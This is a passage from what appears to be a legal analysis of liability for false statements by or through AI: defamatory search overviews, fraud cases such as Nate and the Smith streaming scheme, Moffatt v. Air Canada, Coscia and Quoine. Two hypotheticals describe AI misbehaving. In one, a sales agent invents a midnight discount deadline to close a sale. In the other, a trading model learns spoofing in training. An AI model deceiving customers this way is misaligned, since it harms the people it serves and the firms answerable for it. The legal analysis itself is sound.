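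An order against the first sentence would not cover the other three. A ban on any suggestion that the attorney general has acted against Wolf River would cover all four, but it could also block true reports, perhaps even an accurate summary of this case, which has to mention the false accusation.

German courts generally extend an injunction to later statements with the same core meaning, which should make the Munich order against Google easier to enforce. Even under that approach, an order against one accusation would not cover a different one. In 2025 Google's overviews described Keene as a murderer serving life. Bot Mutiny reports that by July 2026 one allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in September another mentioned a weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge.

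A judge would also have to decide what happens when Google tries to comply and fails. No known method prevents every recurrence, so punishing each one would be harsh, but excusing every honest attempt would leave the order with little force. It might work better to require Google to compare any claim about legal action against Wolf River with the cited pages, and to correct errors within a few days of a complaint. Judges can check whether a company has followed a procedure more easily than whether two sentences mean the same thing, but some judges would not want to supervise a search engine for years.

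### People who repeat the output

On 27 February 2025 a Reddit user posted that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River Electric. A week later someone who had just interviewed for a job there replied that this raised "major red flags". Wolf River blames Google for the post, but the person who wrote it could also be liable, and so could any competitor that used the accusation to win a customer. A competitor would be the more attractive defendant, because it profited from the falsehood and could easily have checked with the attorney general's office.

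Section 230 complicates claims against people who repeat outputs online, because it protects users as well as services when they pass on information that someone else provided. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer word for word into a post could try the same defense, arguing that the chatbot's provider created the text. The defense would be weaker for a user who had steered the chatbot toward the accusation or retold it in new words. It would not cover statements made in a printed newspaper or in person.

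Republishers can still argue that they were not at fault. The Dallas Bar Association notes that courts have yet to decide what negligence and actual malice mean for people who repeat a hallucination. The warnings that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would probably count against a newspaper that printed ChatGPT's accusation about a private person, because the newspaper had been told to check the chatbot's output. A public figure would find it harder to win, since failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice. But a reporter who had already caught the chatbot inventing crimes would have more trouble claiming to have believed the accusation.

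In early 2024, the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued two alleged republishers, a news site in India and Microsoft. The site had used a chatbot to write an article about a broadcaster facing trial for sexual misconduct, and put Fanning's photograph beside it. If the site's staff chose the photograph, they, rather than the chatbot, identified Fanning. Microsoft's MSN portal then showed the article to readers in Ireland. Fanning has never faced such a charge, and he learned of the article when people contacted him about it. The case was still pending when the New York Times reported on it in November 2025.

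A provider may still be liable when the plaintiff sues a republisher. Under the traditional rule, the original publisher is also liable for repetition that it could reasonably have expected, so Google might have to pay for the loss of a customer who heard the accusation from a competitor. Lyrissa Lidsky has suggested that language models may resemble bookshops and libraries more than publishers. Such distributors are generally liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the material was defamatory. On that view, Google would not be liable for the loss of the first customer who cancelled, but it could be liable for cancellations after Wolf River reported the error.

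## Fraud by people who use AI or lie about it

In most fraud cases involving AI, a person told the lie and left emails about it. That makes them simpler than Wolf River Electric's case against Google, where nobody at Google wrote the accusation and the parties have to argue about who knew what. Some fraud defendants lied about what their AI could do, and others used AI to help them deceive. Prosecutors and regulators have charged both groups under ordinary fraud law.

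Government cases differ from the private fraud claim described earlier. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the federal fraud statutes require a lie to be material, meaning capable of influencing the person who hears it. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone justifiably relied on the lie or lost money. The table compares what prosecutors, the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and a private plaintiff must each prove.

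| | Criminal prosecution | SEC lawsuit | FTC case | Private fraud suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard of proof** | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not | More likely than not | More likely than not, or in many states clear and convincing evidence |
| **State of mind** | Intent to defraud | Knowledge or recklessness for some provisions, negligence for others | None for ordinary deception | Knowledge or recklessness |
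| **Reliance and loss** | Neither | Neither | Neither for deception; likely injury for unfairness | Both |
| **Usual result** | Prison, forfeiture | Penalties, repayment, bans on running companies | An order to change conduct, sometimes a payment | Damages |

These standards apply only to contested cases. A company that settles with either agency usually admits nothing, and the agency never has to prove its allegations.

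### The shopping app Nate

Albert Saniger's app, Nate, offered to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. He told investors that AI selected the size, entered the billing details and confirmed the order. According to the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center did much of this by hand. In April 2025, prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison, and the SEC sued him. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations have not been proven.

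Saniger's clearest false statement is in an email to a venture capital fund. In early 2020 an employee of the fund asked him for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) quotes his reply of 28 February, in which he put the success rate at 93% to 97%, and above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order. A defense lawyer could point out that the reply covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that represented the entire world. But the fund had asked about the current rate, and it is hard to see how either qualification could explain the difference between a rate near zero and 93%.

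Saniger is accused of fraud because he allegedly described his AI technology as already working. He had acquired the technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, so he may have expected it to work eventually. Predicting that honestly would not have been fraud, even if he turned out to be wrong.

The claim was material because it affected what kind of business the investors were buying. A company that pays someone to type in each order has costs that rise with every sale, while working software could handle many more orders cheaply. The fund asked about this, which is good evidence that the answer mattered.

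To show scienter, the SEC alleges that engineers regularly told Saniger they had not yet built working AI, and that he ordered them not to discuss its status with other employees. Prosecutors say he also restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep such figures confidential, but this secrecy also prevented Nate's staff from contradicting the sales pitch. An employee messaged him on 11 June 2021 that the rate was "essentially zero". The message is damaging, but it came more than a year after the email to the fund. The government will need the engineers' earlier updates to prove what he knew in February 2020.

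Before the fund invested, its employee bought something through the app, and the purchase appeared to work. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. Securities law forbids deceptive schemes as well as false statements, so the staged demonstrations are a separate basis for liability. In a private suit, they would also help answer the objection that a professional investor should have checked the app, since the fund tried to do so before investing.

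Two funds invested $4 million each in Nate in 2020, and the company sold about $34 million of shares the following year. Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. In June 2022 the technology news site The Information questioned whether Nate really used AI. The company failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost almost everything. Because many startups fail, a private plaintiff might struggle to show how much of the loss the lie caused, which the government doesn't have to prove.

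The SEC could win even if a criminal jury acquits Saniger, because its standard of proof is lower and part of the Securities Act requires only negligence. One of the SEC's claims therefore alleges that he obtained money through false statements "knowingly, recklessly, or negligently". A jury that thought he had sincerely misunderstood his engineers would have to acquit him of fraud, but the SEC could still argue that a careful chief executive would have checked with them.

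MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that the court released Saniger on a $250,000 bond and let him live in Spain. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes the case as the first over AI claims to head toward trial instead of settling, and lists pretrial motions for September 2026 and a conference for 5 November. Public reports had not mentioned a verdict by early December.

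### Investment advisers, a "robot lawyer" and trading software

The SEC's first cases of this kind, in March 2024, were much smaller. Delphia, an investment adviser, claimed to use machine learning to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found that both had advertised AI capabilities they did not have. As Quinn Emanuel recounts, the two companies paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000, respectively, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC brought the cases under the Investment Advisers Act, part of which covers negligent misstatements, so the settlements do not establish that anyone lied on purpose.

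Sincere belief in a product's claims is a defense to wire fraud, but not to an ordinary FTC deception case, because the FTC does not need to prove intent. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The commission issued its final order in January 2025.

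False claims about software have led to criminal convictions. Kubient, an advertising company, sold an AI product that was supposed to detect fake views of online ads. In its offering documents, the company claimed results from hundreds of millions of rows of data, but the SEC alleged that it had analyzed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel prosecution over accounting fraud and received a sentence of a year and a day.

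A jury has also convicted a founder of falsely claiming to have working software. Japheth Dillman's company, Block Bits, raised money for cryptocurrency trading, and Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that he told investors its automatic trading platform was already running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement. *Gaming Company Founder Convicted Of Allegedly Defrauding Investors* (Faridi, 2026) reports that on 24 August 2026, after a ten-day trial, the jury found Dillman guilty of wire fraud and conspiracy over a scheme that took nearly $1 million. Judge Richard Seeborg, who had ruled on Meta's advertising tool in *Bouck*, presided.

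Automatic trading software need not involve AI, so Dillman's conviction is not a precedent about AI claims. But it suggests that jurors can decide such cases without understanding how a neural network works. They had to decide whether the platform was running and, if not, whether Dillman knew. Saniger's jury would face similar questions about Nate. In a newer civil case with the same pattern, the SEC (2026) alleges that Nathan Fuller of Texas raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, partly by promising to trade with proprietary AI bots.

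A fraud case would be harder if the company's AI worked some of the time. If Nate's software had completed 60% of orders, "powered by AI" would have been arguably true, and the case would have depended on specific figures such as the 93%. Quinn Emanuel therefore advises companies to be especially careful with verifiable numbers.

### Songs for an audience of bots

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI to make a fraud larger and harder to detect. Streaming services such as Spotify pool a share of their revenue and divide it among artists and songwriters according to how often listeners play their songs. Smith opened thousands of accounts in invented names and used bots to play his songs on them continuously.

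The Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) quotes an October 2017 email in which the defendant calculated his income from bot plays. His 1,040 bot accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent per play, that came to about $1.2 million a year.

Smith was not yet using AI. The streaming services would notice if a few songs suddenly had millions of plays, and he did not own enough songs to spread the plays thinly. He tried using a music publicist's catalog and selling fake plays to other musicians. In 2018 he turned to the head of an AI music company, who was soon sending him thousands of songs a week. Smith released them under randomly generated song and artist names, such as "Zygotic Washstands" for a song and "Calm Baseball" for an artist.

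Smith's main deception was making it appear that real customers had chosen to play the songs, so the prosecution did not depend on the songs being artificial. He also lied directly when a distributor told him in 2018 that several services had reported abuse, answering, "There is absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever!" When the collective that distributes some songwriting royalties stopped paying him in 2023, his representatives assured it that he had composed the music himself.

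Materiality is easy to show when a company pays for each play. The services and distributors banned artificial plays, and federal rules exclude them from the songwriting royalties that the collective distributes. Smith's emails show his intent to deceive. He told his associates to make the bots undetectable, and wrote in December 2018 that they needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around anti-fraud policies.

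Plaintiffs might have had trouble proving reliance in a private suit. Distributors and at least one service suspected Smith by early 2019, so he could have argued that later payments were the companies' own fault. That argument does not help a defendant in a criminal case.

Smith's lawyers argued at sentencing that the scheme had barely affected other musicians (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). The argument is weak because every dollar he took from the pool came out of someone else's share. But he spread the loss over so many people that few would have found it worthwhile to sue, which is a good reason for the government to prosecute such schemes.

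The indictment charged Smith with three counts, including money laundering conspiracy, and alleged that he took more than $10 million. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count, conspiracy to commit wire fraud. That count carries a maximum sentence of five years, and he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. Prosecutors wanted close to four years. On 6 October 2026 Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months, according to the Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The department attributes the fraud to "super intelligence technology", which exaggerates the role of AI, since Smith used ordinary software to play the songs and told the lies himself.

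### Cloned voices

Impersonation fits fraud law just as well. Suppose a swindler clones a young woman's voice, calls her father and asks for bail money. The swindler knowingly makes a false claim to be the daughter, which would matter to any father. The father relies on that claim and loses his money. The cloned voice makes the lie more convincing, but the police still have to find the caller.

A prominent prosecution over a cloned voice concerned an election instead of money. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging it, and the state charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the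 national Democratic Party had not approved it, and that Biden was not a candidate because he had not entered it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on every count.

At the trial, the defense disputed whether Kramer's conduct met the definitions of two election offenses. Nobody disputed that the voice was fake. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, had already fined him $6 million under a rule against falsifying caller ID, which did not require proof that he had suppressed anyone's vote.

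### When is the toolmaker liable?

The indictment describes the chief executive of the company that made Smith's songs as a co-conspirator, though it neither names nor charges him. Smith allegedly reported the bots' earnings to him, paid him 10% of them, and asked for another 10,000 songs so that he could "spread this out more". Under ordinary conspiracy law, a supplier who knowingly supplies what a fraud requires and takes a share of the proceeds is a participant.

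Most AI providers sell the same service to everyone and know little about any one customer. The FTC tested how far their liability extends in a case against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing service could draft customer reviews and other text. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* explains that the case was part of a campaign against five companies in September 2024. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order*, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake ones. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the commission banned it from offering any review-writing service. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

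A year later, on 22 December 2025, the commission withdrew the ban with Ferguson as chairman (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the FTC was to review its old orders and change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* identifies the withdrawal as the first result of that review. The commission also gave legal reasons, which are more useful to other toolmakers.

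The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* starts from an old rule that a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to mislead the public. It lists three situations in which the rule has applied: a supplier writes deceptive marketing material for a seller to use, sells something inherently deceptive with no honest purpose, or knows or has reason to know that a particular customer will use its product to deceive.

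The commission found that Rytr fitted none of these. It reasoned that Rytr had not created deceptive marketing material itself and that an honest customer could use the service to draft a genuine review. The original complaint alleged that Rytr's records showed some users generating hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that Rytr knew they were deceiving anyone, or even that anyone had published a review. The order repeats Ferguson's objection that the same theory would also make the manufacturers of pencils, printers and billboards liable.

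The comparison with pencils is a poor one because Rytr's service could turn a few words from the user into a detailed review, making up details such as how well a vacuum cleaner worked. If those details are false, it is less obvious that only the customer created the deceptive material. Unlike a pencil maker, Rytr also had records of what its customers produced, and it is difficult to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need ten thousand reviews.

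Still, the commission was right that the complaint had a gap. The FTC had not identified a generated review that misled a shopper, and customers might have discarded the reviews they generated. The FTC had also accused Rytr of unfairness, which requires a practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Without a published review, the FTC had little evidence of injury. A total ban was also a blunt remedy when Rytr could have limited the number of reviews per account.

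The OnlyFake case is closer to the second situation. The website sold digital images of fake passports and driver's licenses. Its operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud involving identification documents, according to the Department of Justice. A fake passport has few honest uses, so prosecutors could infer much of what he knew from what he sold.

A voice-cloning service falls between OnlyFake and Rytr. Film studios and people losing their voices to illness use such services, so cloning is not inherently deceptive. If a swindler used one to imitate the daughter in the earlier example, the provider would probably not be liable under the FTC's current reasoning. That would change if the father reported the account and the provider left it open, because the provider would then have reason to know what the customer was doing. A company that advertised the ability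 to "fool anyone's family" would risk liability even before anyone complained.

The father could not sue under the FTC Act, since only the commission can enforce it. He would have to sue the provider for negligence or for aiding the fraud, and aiding generally requires knowledge of the fraud. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because they knew the Islamic State used their services. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but the Court drew on the general law of aiding and abetting, so AI providers are likely to cite the decision.

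No court reviewed either Rytr decision, and a future commission could return to the earlier view. Its case would be stronger if it matched a company's records to reviews on a shopping site and found an employee who had noticed the accounts generating thousands of reviews. If the company had made sure that no employee looked, the commission could still argue that the company's records gave it reason to know.

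## False statements that no person intended

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about refunds, and the customer won a claim for negligent misrepresentation although nobody suggested that anyone at the airline had meant to deceive. Unlike fraud, negligent misrepresentation does not require intent. In the fraud cases, Michael Smith lied to the music services himself, and prosecutors say Albert Saniger lied to Nate's investors.

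### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the actual rule, that the airline gave no such discount after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about C$1,640, applied within a week, and spent months asking for a partial refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

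Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. It did not explain why, and the argument was weak because companies are ordinarily liable for what their employees tell customers at work. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The case is famous for this argument, but the wording is Rivers's paraphrase of Air Canada's position. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

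Moffatt had no lawyer and had not named a legal claim, so Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. In Canadian law, that claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance and a loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers thought it reasonable to rely on the chatbot because customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. The claim did not depend on what anyone at Air Canada knew or wanted. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

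Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. That is fair, particularly on negligence. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he did not name a precaution it should have taken, and the airline gave him no information about how the chatbot worked. An expert witness like the one OpenAI used in *Walters* might have changed the result. It is also unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used a language model or scripted replies. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools, but if the replies were scripted, it barely extended that law.

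An American in Moffatt's position could have more trouble winning, because the Restatement rule is limited to business transactions. A fraud claim would probably have failed in either country, since no evidence showed that an employee knew in November 2022 what the chatbot was telling people. One employee knew by February 2023, and if the airline had then left the chatbot unchanged, a later customer could have argued that the airline was knowingly repeating a falsehood.

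### The purpose of a program: United States v. Coscia

Software has placed orders on exchanges for decades, so judges in trading cases have already had to look for a state of mind behind automated conduct. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit found evidence of fraudulent intent in the design of a trading program.

Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a commodity at a set price on a later date. His program placed a small order that he wanted other traders to accept, then much larger orders on the opposite side of the market that he didn't want them to accept. In one round of copper trading, it offered to sell five contracts above the market price and then placed large orders to buy at rising prices. These made demand appear higher, and the five contracts sold. The program then did the same in reverse, using large orders to sell, and bought five contracts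 at a lower price. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million this way in about ten weeks of 2011. Congress had outlawed the practice, which traders call spoofing, the year before. It defined spoofing as placing an order "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone accepts.

Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders normally cancel 98% of their orders, so the cancellations alone did not prove much. The design of his program was better evidence. The program withdrew the large orders after a few milliseconds, once one of them started to fill, or when the small order had filled. Jeremiah Park, who wrote it, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". When asked in an earlier deposition why only the large orders had a rule for avoiding completion, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed." Consistent with the request for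 a decoy, other traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of the large ones.

Coscia's main defense was that the orders were real, because anyone quick enough could have accepted them. The judges answered that he had created an illusion of market movement and that he meant to cancel each large order when he placed it. He could not have made a separate decision about each of more than 450,000 large orders, so he must have formed that intention when he commissioned the program and started using it. The court upheld his convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud and his three-year prison sentence. In August 2025, the same court confirmed that spoofing is fraud in a case against three former JPMorgan traders, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

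### The programmer's knowledge: Quoine v. B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract case rather than a fraud case, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a deal.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of the prices on it through its own software. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update that software, so the software lost its connection to outside prices and the list of available orders thinned out. The exchange's system then wrongly calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price on offer. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software was offering ether for 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades.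 Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. In Singapore, a contract can be void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. But nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened. Most of the judges held that the court should examine what the programmer knew, because a program of this kind "will always produce precisely the same output given the same input" and does only what its programmer set it to do. They asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the price, and whether the programmer had acted to exploit that.

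Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had written the price of 10 bitcoin into the software so that the program would have a price to use when the exchange had too few orders, and to protect the firm if a trade occurred then. He knew the order list might empty, but thought it unlikely that anyone would accept the price. The majority found that he had not intended to exploit anyone's mistake, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

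Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen's reaction made the answer easy. When he saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought that people who use computers to trade should not be held to bargains that anyone would recognize as errors.

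Mance's approach seems fairer for deciding whether to undo a bargain, since B2C2 had done nothing to earn its windfall. It would be a poor test for fraud, because it would hold people liable for what they would have known if they had been watching. The majority's approach is closer to scienter. It also counts what the programmer, or whoever runs the program, learns before the contract forms, an important extension that Boonen's case did not need. Someone who discovers that the software is profiting from other people's mistakes and leaves it running to benefit from them cannot rely on having been innocent when writing it.

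### When the deceived party is also software

On 16 November 2026, Jessica Clarke, a federal judge in Manhattan, acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of wire fraud and related charges, a year after a jury had deadlocked. The government had plenty of evidence of planning but could not prove a material false statement.

Pending trades on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, are public. *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million* (Pearl, 2026) explains that some traders run "sandwich bots" that trade just before and just after other people's transactions, which raises the price those people pay. In April 2023 the brothers placed eight bait transactions to attract such bots. The bots' trades went into a block, a batch of transactions waiting to be added to the network's records. An intermediary called a relay held the block and was supposed to reveal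 its contents only after a validator, the participant adding that block, had signed a summary of it. The brothers ran a validator, which signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay released the contents without checking those fields. The brothers then replaced the bait with their own trades and made about $25 million in 12 seconds.

As in any federal fraud prosecution, the lie had to be material. Clarke held that the false fields were not material because they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" (Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*). Prosecutors also treated the signature as a commitment by the validator, but Clarke replied that it only identifies which validator is proposing the block, so that the network's financial incentives can work. Prosecutors further said the brothers had used bait transactions to deceive the bots,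 switching a purchase to a sale. A defense lawyer quoted in DL News' *Court dispatch* argued that the bait made no promise about the order of transactions. Clarke found no material misrepresentation anywhere in the scheme. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her as saying that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of the software's design, which was not enough for fraud.

Clarke did not declare such trades lawful, since she said she was not deciding whether the brothers had violated laws that prosecutors had not charged. But she ordered the clerk to close the case, and under *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) the government cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks.

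Coscia was also trying to fool software. Park understood that Coscia's decoy orders were meant to "get a reaction from the other algorithms", and they did, whereas the relay ignored the brothers' false fields. The brothers' bait transactions are harder to distinguish from Coscia's orders, because they did attract the bots. Clarke relied partly on the setting, and The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her remark that the brothers' trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". Coscia traded on a regulated market with such rules, and Congress had banned his exact tactic.

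Her test for materiality is easy to apply to a relay, because an engineer can read the code to see which fields it checks. A language model processes its entire input, and a small change in wording can alter its response. A prosecutor could therefore more easily argue that a lie was capable of influencing a model, though running the model with and without the lie would provide stronger evidence.

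### Behavior that nobody wrote

Park could explain the rule that cancelled the large orders, and Boonen could explain the figure of 10 bitcoin. A developer who trains a model, by contrast, gives it examples and rewards, and the training process adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the results improve. No line of code contains the resulting behavior, and perhaps nobody decided on it.

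Suppose a firm rewards a trading model for profit, and in training the model learns to place large orders and cancel them. The firm's records would show the same pattern as Coscia's, with most small orders filled and almost no large ones. Coscia's figures confirmed Park's account of what Coscia had asked for. The firm's figures would show only what the model does, and could not prove what anyone at the firm wanted until someone there had looked at them and understood them.

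A company's purpose can still matter when it decides what to reward and which version to release. If engineers compare two models and release one because it makes more money by spoofing, their choice is much like Coscia's instructions to Park. A prosecutor would need test reports and emails to prove this, since examining the model would not show why the engineers chose it.

The majority in *Quoine* limited its test to deterministic programs, which give the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* likewise describes such programs as applying pre-programmed rules to reach pre-set conclusions. Many language models can be made to fit the first description but not the second, because engineers can set them to give the same answer every time but still cannot say in advance what that answer will be. Boonen's knowledge was relevant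 because he had chosen the price himself, which made the program's output predictable. The trial judge in *Quoine* had foreseen the difficulty, remarking that the law would need to develop for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

The rule about later knowledge works best for AI outputs because it does not depend on how the model's behavior arose. A company can read what its model has said even if it could not have predicted it. General awareness that models make things up is probably insufficient, as it was in *Walters*. Someone suing a company usually has to identify a particular person who had the guilty knowledge, much as the "brought home" rule requires in defamation. Deliberate ignorance would not be a safe defense, since the judges in *Quoine* treated shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge.

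### Invented citations and the person who signs

Courts have found false AI statements much easier to deal with in documents filed with them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, every filing must be signed, and the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. If a filing cites a case that does not exist, the judge can ask whether the signer made a reasonable inquiry without deciding who wrote the citation or whether an AI can intend to deceive.

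*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is the best-known example. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and it produced court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited these decisions without reading any of them, and the airline's lawyers could not find them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but said the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

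The lawyers' intent still mattered because Judge Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself. When the opposing side asks for sanctions, an unreasonable failure to check is normally enough, but in the Second Circuit, where Castel sits, a judge who raises the matter himself must find bad faith. Castel found it, partly because the lawyers kept defending the fake decisions after both the airline and the court had questioned them. Under that standard, their belief in ChatGPT might have excused the first filing, but not what they did afterwards.

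A similar rule for businesses would be attractive because it would make somebody responsible for every false statement, but it would be expensive. A lawyer files a limited number of documents and can look up each case in minutes, while a shop's chatbot may hold thousands of conversations a day. A more practical rule would require a manager to approve the prices, deadlines and refund terms that the chatbot may state, and the software to block any others.

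### A deadline that did not exist

Suppose an online mattress shop installs an AI sales agent that can chat with customers and take orders by itself. The manager instructs it only to raise revenue. When a customer says she wants to compare prices, the agent replies, "The $300 discount ends at midnight," but the discount has no end date. She buys the mattress that evening for $900 and discovers the next day that another shop sells it for $750.

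The false sentence was meant to produce a sale, and it cost her $150. A human salesperson who made it up would have committed fraud, but under present law the agent cannot have done so because it is not a person. Some scholars have proposed ways of imputing intent to AI systems. The manager did not know about the sentence, and the instruction to raise revenue does not show a deceptive purpose of the kind in *Coscia*, since shops tell honest sales staff to do the same. The company that built the underlying model was even less involved and does not know when the shop's discounts end.

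The customer's best argument for fraud comes from the Restatement's definition of scienter, which includes people who make a statement knowing they lack the basis they claim or imply for it. If the manager knew that the agent discussed discounts with customers and had no access to the shop's list of promotions, the manager knew the agent had no basis for what it told them. The shop would reply that nobody expected the agent to mention deadlines. On these facts the shop would probably win.

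The shop's legal position gets worse with time. Suppose ten customers complain, and the manager reads the transcripts and sees that the agent has been inventing deadlines, but leaves it alone because sales are up 8%. The next customer who is told of a midnight deadline has a good fraud claim, though the first customer who was told the same thing still does not, because someone at the shop now knows what the agent is saying and wants it to continue.

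She could also bring Moffatt's claim in British Columbia, where a shop that let an agent announce offers without giving it the list of offers would struggle to show reasonable care. In the United States, that claim might fail because it is limited to business transactions. She could instead ask to undo the purchase. Under the Restatement of Contracts, a buyer can generally do this if a material false statement persuaded her to agree and she was justified in relying on it, even if the seller made it innocently. She would return the mattress, recover her $900 and buy the cheaper one. The shop could not avoid this by arguing that no employee had seen the conversation, since the judges in *Quoine* accepted that programs can form binding contracts without anyone knowing the terms.

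Consumer protection law may fit these cases best. Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, but most states have similar statutes that let customers sue, many of them without proof of intent. Few people will sue over $150, but an AI agent may have made the same false statement to thousands of customers, and a regulator or class action lawyers could use its transcripts to identify them all.

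## Is a chatbot a product?

When a chatbot's user is injured or dies, defamation and fraud law are little help if the chatbot said nothing false. The family can still sue for negligence or, if a product caused the harm, under strict liability. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot app was a product for some of the claims against it. Courts had mostly refused to apply product liability law to words and ideas in earlier cases.

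### The mushroom guide and the risk score

In 1988 two people picked and ate wild mushrooms, relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to tell them which were safe. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had bought copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Judge Sneed distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. Under this reasoning, readers could not bring a product liability claim over a book's advice, though they presumably could if its ink poisoned them.

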